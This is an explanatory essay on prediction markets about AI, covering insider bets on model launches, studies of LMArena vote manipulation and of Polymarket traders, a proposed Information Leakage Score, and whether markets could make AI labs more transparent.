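No report from 2025 seems to identify a suspicious leaderboard bet by its wallet, stake and time, which leaves only the general point that some people could have cheated. The example The Information gave in December was a set of bets on GPT-5.2's release.

That is weak evidence that nobody traded on inside information. For a launch, investigators can look for new wallets in the hours beforehand. A leaderboard market has no single moment to check, because it runs for a month and its price can move whenever a company releases a model or LMArena updates the table. An insider's most useful information might also be that a model performs badly. Google won every monthly Polymarket contract from August to December 2025, so an OpenAI employee who knew that a new model had tested badly could have profited by buying the favourite.

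### Rigging the votes

AI companies can lawfully change the ranking by releasing better models, but a bettor could also try to change it by casting dishonest votes. This would require no inside information, and the offence would be closer to manipulation than to insider trading.

Min and colleagues studied how many dishonest votes it would take to raise a model's rank. They built a copy of the voting system from about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, added rigged votes and recalculated the ranking, all without touching the live site. Voting only in battles that included the favoured model was inefficient, because the site has more than 190 models and each appears in about 1% of battles. Moving up one place this way took more than 10,000 votes, or more than 20,000 for a model near the top. A strategy that used every battle could improve a model's rank with hundreds of votes.

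LMArena already looked for bots and unusual voting patterns, and discarded votes when an answer revealed which model wrote it. Min and colleagues suggest that a daily limit on votes from each IP address could stop the less efficient method. They told LMArena about the weakness in September 2024, tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones.

The number of votes needed to change first place depends on how close the leaders are. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing 3 of 57,477 past LMArena votes, or adding 9, could change the top model. The method chose the most influential votes using the full dataset, and the live site has far more votes. An outside voter cannot reverse other people's votes. In LMArena's vision data, adding votes equal to 5% of the total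 did not change the leader.

Changing the top places by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many altered votes on average. Kalshi's contracts use Rank (UB), which takes the margin of error into account, but they break ties by Arena score, so a small change could still decide a close contest. Both studies used past votes to show that rigging is feasible, but neither identifies anyone who has rigged votes to win a bet.

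## What insider bets do to market prices as AI forecasts

An employee who bets on a secret launch date takes money from other traders, but the bet also moves the price, which anyone can read for free, towards the right answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander argued in January 2026 that insider trading should only make prices more accurate, so it is "bad for traders, but good for information-seekers". *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem* quotes two other people who see benefits in it. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, told CBS that it is good for people to bring an edge to the market, but that the platform must be strict about where it draws the line. The economist Robin Hanson would let insiders trade even if that discourages other people from betting, because he puts accurate prices first.

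How much readers gain depends on when the insider buys. The Brier score, a common measure of a forecast's error, is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on a launch this month stays at 20 cents until an employee's purchases push it to 70 cents, and the launch then happens. The Brier score falls from 0.64 to 0.09 when the price rises. But if the employee buys 40 hours before a launch at the end of the month, the price is more accurate for only about 6% of the month, and the average score for the month falls by only about 5%.

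Insiders also make more money if the price stays low while they buy. One account that bet on Maduro's fall paid an average of 7.4 cents a contract and made about $485,000 on a stake of $38,533. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) notes that these bets do not seem to have moved the price much. If the trader knew about the raid, people watching the price learned very little of what the trader knew.

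### Whether other traders leave

The usual objection is that insiders drive away the people they trade against. Informed traders are attracted by the profits they can make from uninformed ones, who may stop betting if they come to think the market is rigged. Later prices would then be based on fewer traders and less money.

A simple version of a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom shows how this happens. A market maker, who posts prices at which others can buy and sell, can't tell which customers know the outcome. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, a share *a* of customers know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. To break even, the market maker has to charge (1 + *a*)/2 for a "Yes" contract and pay (1 − *a*)/2 for one. The prices are 55 and 45 cents if 10% of customers are insiders, and 65 and 35 cents if 30% are. An outsider whose research puts the chance at 60%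 would buy at 55 cents but not at 65, so with 30% insiders that research never affects the price.

The damage on Kalshi seems smaller than this model predicts. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) uses 41.6 million trades to compare markets about one company or person with markets about broad quantities such as inflation or a share index. Trades in the single-name markets had a larger and almost entirely permanent effect on prices, which suggests more informed trading. Yet the gap between buying and selling prices was only modestly wider in those markets, and market makers earned 1.91 cents a contract, compared with 0.82 cents in the broad markets.

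The market makers could afford to lose to informed traders because their other customers paid too much for "Yes". In single-name markets, makers won on 63.4% of contracts and gained 16.34 cents on each, which more than covered an average loss of 23.13 cents on the others. A contract on an OpenAI launch is a single-name market, so its makers may also tolerate some insiders. "Yes" in these markets won less often than its price implied, whether the price was low, middling or high, so the true chance of a launch is probably a little below the contract's price.

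These results come from a period of very fast growth at Kalshi, which checks its customers' identities. They may not hold on Polymarket's offshore exchange, or on Kalshi once fewer optimistic newcomers join.

### The case for policing manipulation instead

Macey and Enriques accept that insiders make trading more expensive for others, but think this matters much less in prediction markets than in the stock market. When shares cost more to trade, companies pay more to raise money. Prediction markets don't finance companies, so a recreational bettor who quits loses some entertainment, and the platforms have their own reasons to keep such customers because they depend on trading fees. Macey and Enriques would still punish people who breach a duty of confidence, but would leave other informed traders alone and concentrate on manipulation.

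They think the worst contracts are on outcomes that a trader can influence. They compare these with a life insurance policy on a stranger, which the law does not recognise because it gives the holder a reason to want the stranger dead. Tom Rietz, a board member of the Iowa Electronic Markets, an academic exchange that began in 1988, takes a similar view. He told Tippie College of Business (2026) that insiders add useful information and that the real problem is "insider control" of the outcome.

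Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, showed how easy such control can be. People had bet only about $50,000 on which words would be used in a Coinbase earnings call, and Armstrong ended the call by reading a list of them. He later described this as trolling. Anyone who knew his plan could have made the prices very accurate by betting, but nobody would have learned anything about Coinbase's business from them.

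This argument gives little support to insider bets on AI launches. Executives can move a launch date, so a contract on it seems close to the type that Macey and Enriques want exchanges to reject. They also make an exception for contracts on specific corporate events, such as a merger. They say insider trading on these may deserve as much scrutiny as it gets in the stock market. A product launch is arguably such an event.

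### Two studies of Polymarket's traders

Mitts and Ofir looked for suspicious trading in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pair of a wallet and a market on five signals: the bet's size compared with other traders' bets, its size compared with the same trader's other bets, its profit, its timing, and how one-sided the trader's bets were. The 210,718 pairs they flagged had a total profit of about $143 million and a win rate of 69.9%, more than 60 standard deviations above chance.

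Random chance is a poor comparison, however, because bets on favourites usually win anyway. Macey and Enriques describe a revised version of the study that compares the win rate with the prices paid instead. Among the flagged pairs whose markets had resolved, 75.03% ended on the winning side, only slightly more than the 74.35% implied by those prices.

The highest-scoring pairs made $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while the lower-scoring pairs made $52.8 million less. But profit is one of the five signals, so some of the winners scored high because they had won. Mitts and Ofir initially called the $143 million a lower bound on profits from informed trading, but no longer do. They say that trading data alone can't show whether anyone breached a duty.

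Roberto Gómez-Cram of London Business School and three co-authors studied which traders make prices accurate. Nechepurenko (2026) describes their method in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*. The researchers replayed the 2023 to 2025 trading histories of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts 10,000 times each, keeping the events, sizes and times of the trades but choosing at random whether the account bought or sold. They counted an account as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of its replays. About 3% of accounts passed, and their trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes. When the researchers split the events into two sets, 44% of the accounts that looked skilled in one set also looked skilled in the other, which is hard to explain by luck.

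Most of these traders are probably not insiders. They traded in 78 markets each on average, and nobody has inside information on that many subjects. Their advantage seems to come mainly from reading public news faster and noticing when related contracts have inconsistent prices. The test requires a history of at least ten events, so it can't identify someone who opens an account to trade on one secret and then leaves.

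The researchers therefore searched separately for likely insiders, using signs such as a new account that bets on one event and then stops trading. They now count 967 such accounts, down from 1,950 in the April 2026 version. The 967 accounts made about 0.2% of trading volume and 1.3% of profits. In the April version, the suspected insiders' bets predicted the outcome well, but a larger volume of these bets did not significantly reduce the error in prices. This is some evidence that insiders don't make the forecasts much better.

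It is less clear what this means for AI markets, because sports, politics and cryptocurrency made up about 90% of the trading in the data. Skilled outsiders can know nearly as much as anyone about a football match, but a launch date is a company secret, so insiders may contribute more to the price in AI markets.

### How accurate AI markets are

Prices in the best-known AI cases look fairly accurate. About a day before the outcome, traders already favoured the right answer on both OpenAI's browser and the date of Gemini 3. But these cases are well known partly because the launches happened. A fair test would compare prices at a fixed time, such as a week before each contract closes, with the results for every AI contract, including those on dates that passed without a launch.

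The record of markets on company earnings is a closer substitute. In *Financial Prediction Markets*, Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied contracts on whether a company would beat analysts' consensus forecast. One day before the results, the markets were right 78% of the time, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts, according to Gómez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* As with an AI launch, some employees know the result early. But unlike most AI launches, earnings come out on a published schedule and follow years of public accounts, so AI markets may well be less accurate.

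Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, analysed Polymarket and Kalshi markets for Asterisk (2026). He found that markets lasting at least 90 days tended to be more accurate when trading volume was higher, but he found no significant relationship in shorter markets. The heavy trading on Gemini 3's release day is therefore not a strong reason to trust that market's price.

### The Information Leakage Score

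Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposes a way to measure how much of the answer was already in the price before the public heard the news. The Information Leakage Score is

(price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

Suppose a contract opens at 0.30, trades at 0.75 just before the company's announcement and resolves at 1. The price moved 0.45 before the news, out of a total move of 0.70, so the score is 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. A score of 0 means the price was at its opening level just before the announcement, and a negative score means it had moved away from the final outcome.

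The score can mislead when the outcome was never in much doubt. A contract that opens at 0.94 and reaches 0.996 before the news scores 0.93, although it rose by less than 6 cents. Nechepurenko therefore leaves out markets that open below 0.10 or above 0.90. This rule also excludes some of the long shots on which inside information is most profitable.

A high score doesn't show that there was a leak. In the example, the price could have reached 0.75 because an employee bought the contract or because outsiders found the model's name in public code. These causes can be hard to tell apart, as they were in the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize market. About 12 hours before the announcement, a large bet raised the eventual winner's chance from 4% to 73%, and many people suspected an insider. Alexander describes an interview with the reported bettor that suggests the bettor found a draft of the announcement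 on the Nobel team's website.

It can also be hard to decide when the news became public. For GPT-5.2, that could be when OpenAI announced the model or when the press reported earlier that a release was close. If the announcement is used, any price rise caused by those reports would count as leakage. In one large market on whether US forces would enter Iran, Nechepurenko got a score of 0.11 using the event time from news reports and −0.33 using a time one hour before the market resolved.

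Deadline markets need a further correction because their prices should fall as time passes without a launch. Suppose a contract on a launch within 30 days opens at 0.60, and the daily chance of a launch, if none has happened yet, stays constant. The chance of no launch in 30 days is 40%, so the chance of none in any 10-day period is the cube root of 0.40, or about 74%. If there has been no launch by day 20, the price should be about 0.26. If it is instead 0.50 just before the company launches that day, the basic score is (0.50 − 0.60)/0.40, or −0.25, which wrongly suggests that traders were becoming less accurate. Measured from the expected 0.26, the score is 0.24/0.40, or about 0.6, which suggests that traders knew a good deal about the launch.

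Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, applied the deadline version of the score to 12,708 Polymarket markets where insider trading seemed plausible. It produced a score for only 88 of them, and just 12 of those scores stayed roughly the same when the assumed time of the news changed slightly. For now, the score is more useful for analyzing a single launch than for monitoring across AI markets.

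### What a forecaster can learn

A sudden rise in the price of a launch contract may be good evidence that a product will come out that week, but forecasters can learn almost nothing from it about what the product can do or whether it is dangerous. They could learn slightly more from a contract on a model's first Arena score, but only about how well users like its answers.

A leak can also make the leaked date wrong, if the company responds by moving the launch. Suppose an employee's bets raise the price of a Wednesday launch from 20 to 80 cents, and the company notices and moves the launch to Thursday. The squared error of the Wednesday price rises from 0.04 to 0.64, so readers would have had a better forecast without the leak.

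Insiders may have no secret to leak about the more distant future. An engineer at an AI company may know next month's launch date, but nobody there knows whether AI will be doing most office work in ten years. Staff who have seen unreleased models may still guess better than outsiders. Alexander's list of important questions missing from the markets includes whether the AI bubble will burst, whether larger models will lead to human-level AI and whether AI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Many questions on his list don't suit an ordinary contract because they are too distant, too conditional or too hard to settle.

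Schwarz lists five possible uses for prediction markets: monitoring risks, interpreting news, planning around government policy, holding leaders to their claims and producing new information. He thinks they work best for monitoring risks such as wars, which interest both traders and readers. He places AI markets under new information and sees some promise in them, but thinks the current ones are too poor to help anyone choose a model or write a regulation. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI, for example, cover too short a period and depend on Arena votes, which he says experts don't consider a credible measure. He also warns that many markets that seem to produce new information only make private information public, and mentions the dismissal at OpenAI.

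### Markets inside companies

A company can also run a market for its own staff, where inside information is welcome. Google and Microsoft have both tried this, and Schwarz set up Google's current internal market in 2020. He describes all such experiments by companies and intelligence agencies as small. Google's first market, in 2005, included many entertaining questions to attract employees, and he did the same with its successor.

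An AI company could use an internal market to find out whether its engineers believe the official launch date. Employees who doubted the date could bet against it without having to contradict a manager in a meeting, and they would have their employer's permission to use confidential information. The prices would have to stay secret, though. If thousands of employees could see that the internal market put the chance of a launch next Tuesday at 95%, any of them could use that number to bet on Polymarket.

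### Whether markets could make AI labs more transparent

AI companies keep much of their work secret, and a public market pays people who know about it to reveal some of it. In principle, traders could bet on whether a lab will publish a safety report with its next model or keep a promise to delay a dangerous one. Outsiders could then take a falling price as a warning that people close to the company expected it to break its word. Such bets would fall under what Schwarz calls accountability, but he found that about two-thirds of the money in those markets was on the Epstein files and most of the rest was on Donald Trump.

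A contract also needs a public fact to settle it. Traders can bet on whether a report will appear, but not easily on whether a lab has hidden a bad test result, because nobody can settle that bet if the result stays hidden. Markets can therefore reveal news that was coming anyway, such as a launch, ahead of time more easily than they can expose what a company never intends to publish.

Outsiders also can't tell from a price why it moved. If an employee bets on a delay, they have to guess whether the cause was a safety test, a chip shortage or a marketing decision, whereas an employee who reports a safety problem to a regulator can describe it and hand over documents. The company might respond to the bet by sharing its plans with fewer staff, leaving even people inside the lab less informed.
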